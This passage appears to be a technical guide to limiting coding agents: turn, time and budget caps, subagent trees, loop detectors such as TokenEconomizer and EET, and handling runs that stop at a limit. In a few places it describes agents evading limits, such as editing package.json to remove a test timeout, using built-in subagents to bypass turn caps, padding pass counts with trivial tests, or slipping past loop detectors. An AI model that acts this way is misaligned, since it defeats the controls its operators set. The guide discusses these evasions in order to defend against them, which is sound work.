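The $10 limit also caps the cost if caching breaks. Without caching, the run would reach the limit at about turn 57, instead of costing more than $38 over the full 120 turns.

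GitHub's defaults would work poorly for this job, because a 20-minute limit would cut off many repairs and a 360-minute limit would let a stuck run occupy the machine for most of the night.

The test timeout is weaker than the other limits because the agent can remove it by editing `package.json` or avoid it by running a different command. The 75-minute limit is in the workflow that GitHub has already started, so editing the local copy doesn't change it for the current run.

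With `dontAsk`, the harness refuses any tool call that the team hasn't approved in advance, rather than waiting for approval while everyone is asleep. The agent may keep trying after a refusal, and the turn limit restricts how long it can do so. The script sends one request, accepts no messages during the run and isn't wrapped in a retry loop, so nothing resets the turn count.

### An interactive session with a person watching

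Now suppose a programmer on the same team uses an agent during the day, through a small chat program built with the same kit. The programmer reads the output as it appears and can send messages at any time.

```
options = ClaudeAgentOptions(
    permission_mode="acceptEdits",
    allowed_tools=["Read", "Glob", "Grep", "Bash(npm *)"],
    max_turns=40,
    max_budget_usd=10.00,
)
```

At about 15 seconds per turn, including the tools, 40 turns take ten minutes, which is a reasonable time to leave an agent working before checking its direction. In the log, 98 of the 140 solved runs had finished by turn 40, so about three in ten successful repairs would reach the limit. That would be far too many for the night job, but here the session stays open, and it takes the programmer only a moment to look at the changes and tell the agent to continue or try something else.

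Each such message starts a new count, so the turn limit applies to one stretch of work, and the money limit has to cover the whole session. For an afternoon with four requests of 25 turns each, the input costs about $3.10 with full caching, and the output costs $0.75. If the cache expires during the three pauses between requests, rereading the history at full price adds about $0.70. The total is around $4.60, so a $10 limit is a little over twice the expected spending. Before relying on this limit, the developer should confirm that it counts spending across messages by setting it to a few cents and sending several.

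The session has no total time limit because the clock would keep running while the programmer read the code or went to lunch. The 360-second limit on test runs stays because a programmer who has switched to another window won't notice a hung command. If a programmer runs one session on each of 22 working days, a provider limit of $220 a month allows every session to reach its maximum cost.

In `acceptEdits` mode, the agent can edit files and use common file commands without asking. The settings also allow `npm` commands without a prompt, because a programmer who was asked before every test run would soon start approving prompts without reading them. For most other commands, the chat program asks the programmer first, so an agent that tries unusual ones has to wait for an answer.

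## Setting limits for subagents

A programmer can follow the main agent's output as it appears, but a subagent does most of its work out of sight. The main agent's turn limit doesn't restrict that work, because a subagent's whole run can happen within one of the main agent's turns.

The isolation is also the reason to use subagents. OpenAI recommends them for exploring code, running tests and reading logs, all of which produce output that would clutter the main agent's context. If a search takes 30 turns and each turn adds 1,500 tokens, about 45,000 tokens stay in the subagent's context. The main agent gets a report of perhaps 500 tokens, so it avoids reprocessing about 2.2 million tokens over its next 50 calls.

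The main agent can't tell whether a subagent is stuck. In Claude Code, subagents run in the background by default, and the main agent gets a notification when one ends. According to Anthropic, if the user asks about progress before then, Claude reports that the subagent is still running. It would give the same answer for a subagent that is about to finish and for one that has repeated the same search 200 times. A full context window won't stop the subagent, because Claude Code compacts subagents' histories too. A person can check the transcript, but nobody does that during an unattended job.

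### How a tree multiplies a turn limit

Suppose every agent may take T turns and starts b subagents, down to d layers below the main agent. The first layer has b agents, the second b², and so on, which gives

```
total turns = T·(1 + b + b² + … + b^d) = T·(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1)
```

If b is 1, the tree is a chain and the total is T·(d + 1). The table uses 30 turns and three subagents per agent. The cost column assumes the earlier prices, full caching, and a fixed 15,000 tokens for every agent, so the input for a 30-turn run costs about $0.49.

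| Layers below the main agent | Agents | Turns | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 120 | $2 |
| 2 | 13 | 390 | $6 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,200 | $20 |
| 4 | 121 | 3,630 | $59 |
| 5 | 364 | 10,920 | $178 |

None of these agents exceeds its 30-turn limit. About two thirds of the agents are in the deepest layer, so removing that layer cuts the total by roughly the same fraction.

The number of subagents per agent is harder to control than the depth. An agent that starts three subagents on each of its 30 turns starts 90 in total. If each of those starts 90 more, there are 8,191 agents including the first, and at 30 turns each they use 245,730 turns.

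A single careless instruction can produce such a tree. Most Claude Code subagents load the same `CLAUDE.md` project instructions as the main agent. If those include an instruction to give each part of a job to a separate subagent, every subagent that loads them may split its own part again. OpenAI's *Subagents* warns of the same effect in Codex when someone raises the depth limit. In Claude Code, setting `omitClaudeMd: true` in a subagent's definition keeps the project file out of its starting context. A simpler solution is to put instructions about delegating in the request to the main agent, because subagents don't receive that request.

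### Five limits for one tree

A tree needs five limits, because each of them leaves a gap that another one closes.

- A turn limit on each subagent stops a single search from running all night. It doesn't restrict how many searches there are.
- A depth limit stops subagents from splitting their tasks again and again. The main agent can still start hundreds of subagents directly.
- A limit on how many run at once slows the spending and protects the machine, but a new subagent can start whenever an old one ends. With 20 places and five minutes per subagent, 1,920 subagents can run in an eight-hour night, at an input cost of about $940 if each takes 30 turns.
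- A limit on the total number started closes that gap. It has to count restarts as well as new subagents.
- A shared budget, in money or tokens, caps the whole tree whatever its shape.

The shared budget is the most important of the five, and a team that can set only one should choose it.

A limit on the number of agents wouldn't have helped much in a case from November. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, 2026) describes a single prompt that kept a team's agents busy for 23 hours. Of the 3.57 billion tokens, 2.34 billion went to 22 long-lived "teammates", which are agents that Claude Code runs as separate sessions. Each used about 106 million tokens on average. Twenty-two agents is not unusual, and most of the use came from how long each one kept working. (The bill was probably much smaller than the token count suggests, since long runs reread mostly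 cached text.) Claude Code's limit on subagents running at once doesn't cover teammates, which have their own limits.

### The settings in three products

The Claude Code settings below date from late November 2026, and the Gemini CLI settings from August. For Codex, the table combines OpenAI's settings from June and September, because some changed in between.

| Limit | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
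|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per subagent | `maxTurns`, optional | No setting listed | `max_turns`, default 30 |
| Time per subagent | No setting listed | 1,800 seconds, for workers in batch jobs only | `timeout_mins`, default 10 |
| Depth | Three layers by default | `agents.max_depth`, default 1 in June, not listed in September | One layer, fixed |
| Running at once | 20 by default | `agents.max_threads`, default 6 in June; since renamed `agents.max_concurrent_threads_per_session` | No setting listed |
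| Total started | No limit | No setting listed | No setting listed |
| Shared budget | `max_budget_usd` in the Agent SDK | `features.rollout_budget`, off by default | No setting listed |

Gemini CLI has the strictest depth rule. According to Google's *Subagents*, a subagent can't call another subagent, even if its definition gives it every tool. There is therefore never more than one layer of subagents, and the main agent starts all of them. The drawback is that a subagent can't divide a large task among other subagents. The default ten-minute limit is also short for work that involves tests, since five runs of a two-minute test suite would use all of it. Gemini CLI's browser agent is also limited to 100 tool calls per task.

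In Claude Code, a team can change the depth limit for nested subagents with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`, and a value of 1 turns nesting off. Anthropic suggests nesting for a reviewer that starts one verifier for each problem it finds. That is a sensible use, but a reviewer that finds 40 problems starts 40 verifiers, and no setting caps the total.

When 20 subagents are already running, Claude Code rejects the next one with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. This is safer than queuing the request. If each of the 20 were waiting for a subagent it had started, and those new subagents were queued for a free place, none of them could ever finish. Claude Code doesn't check the limit when Claude resumes a finished subagent, and doesn't enforce it at all in sessions that use "ultracode" mode.

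Both Claude Code and Codex enforce the depth limit mainly by removing the ability to start more agents. *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, a change to Codex's source code, turns off the multi-agent feature for any subagent at the limit. The model then does the work itself instead of using turns on requests that the harness would refuse. OpenAI's September list leaves out `agents.max_depth`, so anyone who relies on that setting should check that their version still enforces it.

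Codex's shared token budget limits total use whether an agent starts many subagents, subagents start their own, or a single agent runs for a long time. However, it doesn't reserve tokens for any one agent. Codex also has no turn limit for subagents, so a subagent stuck on a search can use up tokens that the main agent needed to repair the code.

According to rka-oai, in *[codex] add shared rollout token budgets*, the budget counts the tokens that the models generate and the input that doesn't come from a cache. Starting new agents therefore uses it up faster than continuing a long run. If a new agent's first 15,000 tokens aren't in the cache and count in full, starting six agents takes 90,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget before any of them does any work. Codex also reminds the agents how much is left, by default after every tenth of the budget. When several agents work in parallel, the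 remainder may drop sharply between one agent's calls.

### Subagents that inherit the parent's history

The cost table assumes that subagents start with a fresh context, but some inherit the conversation so far. Claude Code calls these forks. A Codex user reports in *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* that 360 subagents started from a long conversation used 2.6 times as much of the allowance as 352 started from a new session on a colleague's machine. This is a single comparison, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere. Another user then read the source code and found that newer versions of Codex pass on the parent's history by default, except for items such as reasoning and traces of tool calls.

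A ratio of that size is plausible. If a subagent inherits 75,000 tokens of history on top of its fixed 15,000, all of it already in the cache, and takes 30 turns, its input costs about 2.3 times as much as a fresh subagent's. But Anthropic points out that a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background, because the fork reuses the parent's cache and doesn't have to gather the background again. So inheriting the history is worthwhile for trying a second approach to the same bug, but wasteful for looking up where a function is defined.

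### What the parent receives from a stopped subagent

When a Claude Code subagent reaches `maxTurns`, the main agent receives its output so far, which Claude Code marks as partial. Suppose a search agent runs out of turns after checking half the project, and its last message is "no other uses of this function so far". Without the mark, the main agent might take this for a complete answer and delete a function that the other half still needs.

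A subagent stopped by a server error returns a less useful result. If the main agent was waiting for the subagent, the main agent gets any text the subagent had written, with a note that the work is unfinished. If the subagent had made only tool calls, it returns just an error, so asking subagents to write down their findings as they go protects against losing everything.

In Codex, an exhausted budget stops the main agent too, as rka-oai explains, so no agent is left to summarise what the subagents found. Any edits they made are still on disk. In batch jobs, where Codex starts one worker for each row of a table, a worker that ends without reporting leaves an error in its row, so a person can see which items are missing.

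Google describes `max_turns` as the number of turns a subagent may take before it must return. That description doesn't cover whether the main agent can tell an interrupted report from a finished one. A team can test this by setting the limit to 1 and asking a question that needs several searches.

Stopping a subagent may not stop the subagents it started. In scripted Claude Code runs, a nested subagent working in the background can keep running after its parent ends, and it then reports to the main agent.

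The main agent's most natural response to a partial result is to ask for the rest. In Claude Code, it can resume the stopped subagent with its full history, which starts a new run. If each new run gets a full allowance of turns, a subagent limited to 30 turns can take 120 after three resumes. At the earlier prices, the input for those 120 turns costs about $4.30 because the history keeps growing, while the input for four fresh runs of 30 turns costs $1.95. Fresh runs may repeat the same failed search four times, though. In the worst case, a main agent with 120 turns restarts a 30-turn subagent on every turn, allowing 3,600 subagent turns.

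The subagent's limit then applies to each run separately, and the main agent's model decides whether to start another run. An instruction such as "do not restart a failed subagent" may help but doesn't enforce anything. The program has to count restarts toward the total number of subagents. It can also refuse restarts, as Claude Code does for a subagent that the user has stopped by hand. If Claude sends that subagent a message, Claude Code rejects it and reports to Claude that the agent was cancelled.

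A Codex subagent can run more turns after finishing its first task because it is a thread that can receive another message. Shi, in *codex source dive subagents*, contrasts this with an ordinary function call, which ends when it returns a result. A count that covers only new subagents would miss the additional turns.

In *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, a user reports that an overnight run repeatedly restarted a task and used the remaining 80 percent or more of a weekly allowance, plus over $700 in extra credits, with almost nothing to show for it. The run issued 35 packets of work while the list of files in scope grew from 35 to 112. The user doesn't blame subagents in particular, but the run stopped only when it hit the account's spending cap, which counted all the packets together.

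### Search, test and repair

Suppose the team with the nightly repair job wants to split the work among three Claude Code subagents. The main agent reads the failing test, decides what to ask and passes the findings on. It now needs only 30 turns of its own.

| Subagent | Tools | Turns | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Read, Grep, Glob | 20 | A question that takes more than 20 turns is usually too broad, and the main agent can ask a narrower one. |
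| Test runner | Read, Bash | 6 | It runs the suite, reads the log, and may run the suite once more to see whether a failure comes and goes. The rest is spare. |
| Fixer | Read, Grep, Glob, Edit, Bash | 60 | In the log, 124 of the 140 solved repairs took 60 turns or fewer, and those runs included the searching. |

The definition of the search agent goes in `.claude/agents/search.md`:

```
---
name: search
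description: Finds where code is defined or used. Changes nothing.
tools: Read, Grep, Glob
maxTurns: 20
---
Answer with file names and line numbers.
Write down each finding as soon as you have it,
and list the folders you have not searched yet.
```

The spelling of `maxTurns` matters because Claude Code ignores any field it doesn't recognise and reports no error. Gemini CLI's agent files use `max_turns`. If a team copied a search agent's file from Gemini CLI into Claude Code without renaming the field, that line would not limit the agent's turns.

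The search agent has no Bash tool because a shell command can change files even when the Edit tool is unavailable. In Codex, `sandbox_mode = "read-only"` gives similar protection and still allows shell commands. However, the permissions the user has chosen for the current session override those in a new subagent's file, so a search agent marked read-only can lose that protection if the user started Codex with `--yolo`.

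The project's `settings.json` holds the limits on the tree:

```
{
  "env": {
    "CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH": "1",
    "CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS": "1",
    "CLAUDE_CODE_FORK_SUBAGENT": "0"
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Agent(general-purpose)", "Agent(Explore)", "Agent(Plan)"]
  }
}
```

A depth of 1 means only the main agent can start subagents. Running one subagent at a time is slower, but nobody is waiting at night, and it prevents two fixers from editing the same file. The last environment variable stops Claude from starting forks by itself. The `deny` list blocks the built-in subagents, which the main agent could otherwise use to get around the turn limits in the team's three files.

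Claude Code has no setting for the total number of subagents, but a hook can supply one. The team registers this script to run before every call to the Agent tool, which starts a subagent, and the SendMessage tool, which can resume one:

```
#!/bin/sh
count=/tmp/nightly-repair-launches
echo x >> "$count"
if [ "$(wc -l < "$count")" -gt 12 ]; then
    echo "No more subagents in this job. Use the reports you have." >&2
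    exit 2     # blocks the call and shows Claude the message
fi
```

The job deletes the count file before it starts the agent. On Linux and macOS, the script must be executable, or the hook fails and blocks nothing. The count also includes messages that correct a running subagent, so the limit of 12 is slightly stricter than it looks.

The limit of 12 launches comes from a plan for a difficult night, with three searches, five test runs and two repairs, plus two spare launches. If the ten planned subagents and the main agent use all their turns, the total is 240. With full caching and 500 generated tokens per turn, that costs about $6.30, which is within the job's existing $10 budget. The budget includes subagents' spending, so it also limits the cost of cases the plan doesn't cover. For example, twelve fixers at 60 turns each would cost about $22, but the budget would stop the job soon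 after the fifth.

The time limit can stay at 75 minutes. The 240 turns take 40 minutes at ten seconds each, and five runs of the full suite add another ten. That leaves 25 minutes for the fixer to run single tests and for the test runner to repeat a test with a doubtful result. In Gemini CLI, the same fixer would need a higher `timeout_mins`, since 60 turns at ten seconds each use up the default ten minutes even without any tests.

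Before the first night, the team should try the job with the search agent's `maxTurns` set to 1 and the launch limit set to 2. Claude Code should mark the first report as partial. If the main agent then tries to continue the search, the hook should allow one more launch or resume and block any after that. If a third attempt goes through, either the settings haven't loaded or the main agent is starting work in a way the hook doesn't count.

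## Detecting a stuck run before it reaches the limit

The nightly job's main agent gets 120 turns when it works alone, so an agent that gets stuck at turn 15 can waste another 105 before the limit stops it. At the earlier prices, ending that run at turn 30 would cut its input cost from about $4.30 to $0.49. To end it early, the harness has to distinguish a stuck run from a long one that is still making progress.

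The number of turns is a poor guide to whether a run will fail. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) profiled Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on 60 SWE-bench tasks from six projects. The ten failed runs made up 17 percent of the tasks but 32 percent of the spending. On Matplotlib tasks, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, so a limit between the two might have caught the failures. On tasks from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31, too close for any turn limit to separate them. These averages are rough because each project had only ten tasks.

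### Signs of a stuck run

The easiest sign of a stuck run to detect is a repeated tool call with the same arguments. The harness records each call's tool name and arguments and compares them with those of later calls. It should compare the results too, because an agent that runs the same test command after every edit is working normally.

An error that recurs after different edits is harder to recognise, because line numbers and other details change. Li and colleagues take the first error line of each failing output and remove numbers, memory addresses and file paths, so that outputs that fail in the same way match. In their profile, nine of the ten failed runs repeated an error, but so did 36 of the 50 successful ones. A harness that stopped runs at the first repeated error would have ended four successful runs for every failed one.

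An agent that alternates between making an edit and undoing it may never make the same call twice in a row. To catch this, the harness can hash the project's files after each edit, producing a short fingerprint that changes whenever the files do. If a hash matches an earlier one, the files have returned to an earlier state. One return is normal, since undoing a bad edit is sensible, but several suggest the agent is stuck in a loop.

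The number of passing tests measures progress more directly. If it rises from 30 to 34 to 37, the run is probably worth continuing. A flat count is harder to interpret, because when only one test fails, the count can't rise until the agent has fixed the bug. An agent can also raise the count by adding trivial tests, so the harness should only count passing tests from a fixed list.

A second model can read the recent trajectory and judge whether the agent is making progress. It may detect that ten differently worded searches are all for the same missing function, which a comparison of calls would overlook. But it costs money and makes mistakes, so a harness should use it sparingly.

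### A small detector

The detector below uses every sign except the second model. It runs after each turn and acts when it finds at least two signs, or when four identical calls return identical results.

```
check(log, redirects):
    recent = last 12 turns, but none from before the last redirect
    signs = 0
    if the last 4 turns in recent have the same call and result:
        signs += 2
    if any error line (without numbers and paths) occurs 3 times in recent:
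        signs += 1
    if at least 2 edits in recent put the files back into an earlier state:
        signs += 1
    if recent has 4 or more test runs and none passed more tests than the first:
        signs += 1

    if signs < 2:       return "continue"
    if redirects == 0:  return "redirect"    # send the model a message
    return "stop"
```

In this invented run, the agent is trying to fix one failing test out of 42. The letters stand for states of the files.

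| Turn | Call | Result | Files | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 41 pass; "expected 14:00, got 12:00" | A | 0 |
| 2 | Read `dates.py` | Contents of the file | A | 0 |
| 3 | Edit: convert to local time | Done | B | 0 |
| 4 | Run the tests | 41 pass; "expected 14:00, got 15:00" | B | 0 |
| 5 | Undo the edit | Done | A | 0 |
| 6 | Edit: ignore the time zone | Done | C | 0 |
| 7 | Run the tests | 41 pass; "expected 14:00, got 11:00" | C | 1 |
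| 8 | Edit: convert to local time | Done | B | 2 |

At turn 7, the detector counts a third occurrence of the same error, because the three messages differ only in their numbers. At turn 8, the files return to an earlier state for the second time, and the harness sends a redirect. The message could list the three failures and two returns, and suggest reading the test before editing again. If the agent keeps switching between B and C, running the tests after each switch, the detector stops it at turn 13. Checking only for identical consecutive calls would not have caught this loop.

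The thresholds are guesses, and a team should test them on its own logs before letting the detector stop any runs. For example, it could replay the 140 solved runs from the invented log and count how many the detector would have interrupted.

### Detectors in current harnesses

Several harnesses include such a detector. The thresholds below come from the OpenHands documentation; *loop_detection.go*, a source file in the coding agent Crush; and *feat: add configurable tool loop detection*, a change to the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. The figure of five identical calls for Gemini CLI comes from a code comment in koda-core, another harness that uses the same number. The timing of Gemini CLI's model check comes from *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026).

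| Harness | What it looks for | Threshold | On a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Same call with the same result | 4 times | Can halt the run |
| OpenHands | Same call with an error | 3 times | Can halt the run |
| OpenHands | Two calls and their results alternating | 6 cycles | Can halt the run |
| OpenHands | Messages from the agent without progress | 3 in a row | Can halt the run |
| Gemini CLI | Identical calls | 5 in a row | Redirects, then ends the run |
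| Gemini CLI | A loop, in the judgement of a second model | First check at turn 40, then every 10 turns by default | Redirects, then ends the run |
| Crush | Same call among the last 10 steps | More than 5 times | Reports a loop |
| OpenClaw | Repeated calls, polling or alternation without progress | Warning at 10, critical at 20 | Warns or blocks, depending on the pattern |

OpenHands and Gemini CLI have detection on by default, while OpenClaw has it off.

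Small details in how a detector compares steps affect which loops it catches. OpenHands compares both the call and the thought the model wrote alongside it, so a model that explains the same call in new words each time would escape detection. Crush can catch repeated calls that have other calls in between, but it misses a strict alternation between two calls. Each call then appears exactly five times in ten steps, and the rule requires more than five.

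Gemini CLI gives the agent one chance to recover. In the code for aishaneeshah's *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, the harness interrupts the model and sends it a description of the suspected loop, with a request to confirm that it is making progress and, if not, to rethink its approach. A second detection ends the run, even if it is a different kind of loop. Gemini CLI's settings list a fast model for the model check and a stronger one for a double check.

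Some harnesses ignore earlier repetition once the user sends a new message. OpenHands analyses only what happened after the last user message, and Gemini CLI resets its detector on each new prompt. A script that sends "continue" whenever the agent stops could therefore keep a loop going. The kit from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, keeps its counts of repeated calls after a new message, so it can still catch an agent that immediately resumes repeating itself.

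### False alarms and missed loops

Suppose an agent starts a 15-minute build and checks its status every 30 seconds, getting "running" each time. The small detector above would count four identical calls with identical results and send a redirect after two minutes, then stop the run two minutes later, although nothing is wrong. OpenClaw has a separate check for polling. Another change to its code, *feat: add stuck loop detection and exponential backoff infrastructure for agent polling*, also deals with longer pauses between polls. If the pause starts at 30 seconds and doubles each time, the agent needs only five polls to cover the 15 minutes. A single command that waits for the build to finish avoids the problem, as long as it has a time limit.

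Loop detectors have raised false alarms. LyalinDotCom, in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, reports that a single slow text search in a large code base triggered Gemini CLI's warning. *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection* describes a user who asked the code editor Cursor for an internet address in binary. The answer contained long runs of zeros, so Cursor flagged the zeros as a repeating response and cut the answer off.

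A second model that checks for loops also raises false alarms if its prompt leaves out the task. Gemini CLI's model check used to flag agents as stuck when they were adding the same header to many files, because its prompt included only the recent turns and not the user's request. SandyTao520 added the request to the prompt, instructed the model to compare file paths and other arguments, and moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40.

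Suppose an agent is looking for a function that a build tool hasn't generated yet. It searches for `parse_date`, `parseDate`, `date_parser` and seven other names. All ten searches find nothing, but no two calls are the same. DeepEval, a tool for testing agents, never counts a refined search as a repeat. OpenRouter says its detector doesn't catch loops with changing inputs either.

Extra rules can cover some of these cases. *pi loop police*, an extension for the coding agent Pi, blocks a search for the same pattern in three different places. It also blocks further reading when at least 40 percent of the last ten reads were of unchanged files the agent had already read. Neither rule would catch the ten searches with different names. A rule against ten empty searches in a row would catch them, but it would also interrupt an agent that is correctly checking that ten old functions are no longer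 used.

Loosening the comparison catches more loops and causes more false alarms. Removing numbers from error messages let the small detector match the three wrong times, but it would also make "40 errors" and "3 errors" look the same, even though an agent that goes from 40 to 3 has fixed nearly everything.

### EET: stopping with the help of past runs

In *EET*, Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use past runs to help decide when an agent should stop. They ran each agent on 207 tasks and had the model summarise every successful run, covering the task, the main steps, and how confident it was in the result and why. For a new task, EET finds the past task with the most similar description and, if it is similar enough, shows the agent that summary. After each edit and each test run, the agent rates its confidence that the task is solved from 0 to 100. It stops working on the patch if the rating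 is above 90.

When an agent writes several patches for a task and chooses one, EET rates each finished patch and requests no more if the score is above 90 or below 40. Only the lower threshold is meant for hopeless tasks. The upper one stops work that is probably finished, so EET is only partly a detector of stuck runs.

Guo and colleagues tested it on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

| Agent | Model | Solved without EET | Solved with EET | Change in cost |
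|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-5-mini | 33.2% | 41.0% | −55.1% |
| Agentless | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.6% | 49.8% | −32.2% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 56.6% | −19.4% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4% | 67.0% | −19.3% |
| TRAE Agent | GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 66.2% | −28.2% |
| TRAE Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 70.0% | −36.7% |

Guo and colleagues also tried Gao and Peng's extendable turn limit, starting at the 25th percentile and extending to the 50th. It can't be applied to Agentless, so a fair comparison covers only the other four rows. In those rows, the turn limit cut costs by 41 percent on average but lowered the solve rate by 10.7 percentage points. EET cut costs by 26 percent and left the solve rate almost unchanged. However, this turn limit was tight. Gao and Peng lost far fewer tasks with limits at the 75th percentile, which Guo and colleagues didn't compare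 with EET.

The past runs mainly keep the solve rate from falling. When Guo and colleagues removed them from TRAE Agent with GPT-5-mini but kept early stopping, the cost fell by 59 percent and the solve rate by 10.4 points. With the past runs but no early stopping, the agent cost 3 percent more than without EET.

The confidence scores are useful, but a high score doesn't guarantee a correct patch. Patches that scored above 90 passed the tests 64 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the agent and model.

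The savings in the table also don't include the cost of preparing the past runs. For Mini-SWE-Agent, that preparation cost $7.10 with GPT-5-mini and $21.20 with DeepSeek-V3.2, more than twice what EET saved on the 500 tasks. A team using that agent would need to run over 1,000 tasks to break even.

Guo and colleagues report that EET stopped 14 percent of tasks early for Agentless with GPT-5-mini, but that figure probably leaves out some early stops. Agentless normally writes four patches per task, so even if all of those tasks had stopped after one patch, the average number of patches would have fallen only to about 3.6. The reported averages are 2.0 for solved tasks and 2.7 for unsolved ones.

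### TokenEconomizer: redirecting before stopping

TokenEconomizer is a program that runs alongside an agent and tries to lower its costs. Its failure-loop check works like this:

1. It takes the turn counts of earlier successful runs in the same project, finds the 90th percentile and multiplies it by 1.25. If the 90th percentile is 40 turns, the budget is 50. Going over the budget doesn't end the run by itself.
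2. After each tool call, simple rules look for repeated errors, a high number of errors, or a run that is over budget.
3. If the rules find something, a second model reads a digest of the last 24 actions, at most once every five turns. It has to be at least 70 percent confident to call the agent stuck.
4. The first time this happens, the agent gets a short message that names the pattern and suggests a different next step.
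5. If the pattern returns and the second model again finds the agent stuck, the run ends.
6. From 2.5 times the budget, the program can end the run without asking the second model. This requires repeated edits to one file or edits to at least three, six or more errors, and at least a fifth of the failing outputs repeating an earlier error.

On one Sphinx task, the agent had edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. After the redirect, it looked at the existing tests, ran them and finished after 31 turns, compared with 42 without TokenEconomizer. On a task from xarray, a library for labelled data, the budget was about 10 turns, and the program ended the run after 25. The agent had also failed that task without TokenEconomizer, after 32 turns.

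Across 277 SWE-bench tasks and five combinations of agent and model, TokenEconomizer cut costs by 18.4 to 30.9 percent. Most of the savings came from hiding tools the agent didn't need and telling it useful facts about the project, such as how to run its tests, rather than from stopping loops. In Claude Code, the failure-loop check alone cut costs by 7.1 percent with Sonnet 5 and 5.4 percent with Opus 4.8. The check had no clear effect on the solve rate, which rose by 1.5 points with Sonnet 5 and fell by 1.4 with Opus 4.8.

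These savings are small compared with the 32 percent of spending that went to failed runs in the profile. A failing run often looks like any other at first, and much of the money has been spent by the time the signs are clear. The check also intervened in few runs, redirecting about one in ten and ending fewer than one in twenty.

Setting the budget also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. Li and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to determine this, but a team would need its own signal, such as whether a reviewer accepted the change.

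### Why a detector still needs a turn limit

An agent could get past every check in TokenEconomizer. If it fails with a new error each time, it never meets the conditions for a forced stop, and if the second model keeps finding signs of progress, the run continues. By the standard of Hou and colleagues, these checks do not bound the run. Neither do Gemini CLI's default settings, which include loop detection but no turn limit.

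A turn limit only counts turns, so it also stops loops that a detector misses. koda-core combines its check for five identical calls with a limit of 200 turns for the main agent, which the user can extend, and 20 for subagents. The limit should also cover turns that follow a redirect. Gemini CLI does this by subtracting one turn from the remaining allowance before it sends the redirect message. If only one turn is left, it ends the run instead.

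A turn limit cuts off slow agents as well as stuck ones. With a detector that catches stuck runs early, a team can keep a limit of 120 turns for difficult repairs without paying for all 120 each time an agent repeats the same failed edit.

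## What to do when the limit is reached

When the nightly repair agent reaches its limit, it may be one edit away from a fix, or it may have spent 90 turns on a wrong idea. The script that started it has to recognise that the limit ended the run and save the agent's work before the script or a person can decide how to go on.

### What the calling program receives

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a run normally ends with a result message whose `subtype` field gives the reason it stopped. The value is `success` if the model ended the loop, `error_max_turns` if the run reached the turn limit, and `error_max_budget_usd` if it reached the spending limit. All three messages contain the session ID, the number of turns and the cost, but only a `success` message contains the final text.

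A single-shot call to `query()` delivers this message and then raises an error. A streaming session stays open after reaching a limit, so the program can send another message.

A script that reads only the final text can go badly wrong here. Suppose it asks an agent to list the security problems in a change, ignores any error, and approves the change if the list is empty. If the agent reaches its limit halfway through the files, there is no text, and the script approves code that the agent never read. The script should check the subtype first:

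```
ending, session_id, answer = "no_result", None, None
try:
    async for message in query(prompt=task, options=options):
        if isinstance(message, ResultMessage):
            ending = message.subtype
            session_id = message.session_id
            if ending == "success":
                answer = message.result
except Exception as error:
    print(error)        # reaching a limit also leads here
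```

Even after `success`, the script still has to run the tests.

The harness doesn't undo edits when it stops a run. If the agent renamed a function on its last turn and planned to update the callers on the next one, the project no longer works, and any job that starts in the same folder starts with broken code. On a machine that GitHub provides for a single job, the edits disappear when the job ends, so the script must save them first. A plain `git diff` leaves out new files, but `git add -A` followed by `git diff --cached` includes them, except those the project tells Git to ignore.

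A patch also misses changes outside the repository. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) built a task in which part of the agent's progress was in a database. New agents that started from a snapshot of the whole machine finished the task in four of five attempts, while those that started from a patch or from nothing never finished it.

### Four ways to go on

The costs below are for 40 more turns after a run stops at turn 80. They cover input only, at the earlier prices with full caching, and are based on the assumption that compaction leaves a 15,000-token summary.

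| Option | Record of failed attempts | What the next run lacks | Input cost | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More turns in the same context | All of it stays | Nothing | $2.13 | The run was making measurable progress |
| Compact and continue | Whatever the summary keeps | Exact outputs, perhaps early instructions | $0.95 | The same, but the context is nearly full |
| Fresh start with a short note | Only the note | The agent's reasoning and its knowledge of the code | $0.73 | Progress had stopped, or the diagnosis is doubtful |
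| Hand over to a person | The note, the patch and the transcript | Nothing, if the script saved all three | – | The task needs a decision, access or knowledge that the agent lacks |

Resuming a session restores its full history, including the files the agent read, its analysis and its failed attempts. This suits an agent that has updated 30 of 40 files and needs more turns for the other ten. It's a poor choice for an agent with a wrong diagnosis, because all the reasoning built on that diagnosis comes back too. The restored history can also be out of date if someone has edited the files since the run stopped.

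Compaction gives the agent more room, but the model that made the mistake usually decides what to keep. One developer stopped relying on compaction for long tasks because it was hard to see which assumptions had survived (slhck.info, 2026). With Anthropic's kit, a team can list in `CLAUDE.md` what the summary must preserve and use a hook to save the full transcript before each compaction.

In Anthropic's tests of long coding runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Starting a new agent with a fresh context and a written handover fixed this, but compaction did not. Opus 4.5 largely lacked the problem, so the team dropped the restarts.

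### Experiments on continuing and restarting

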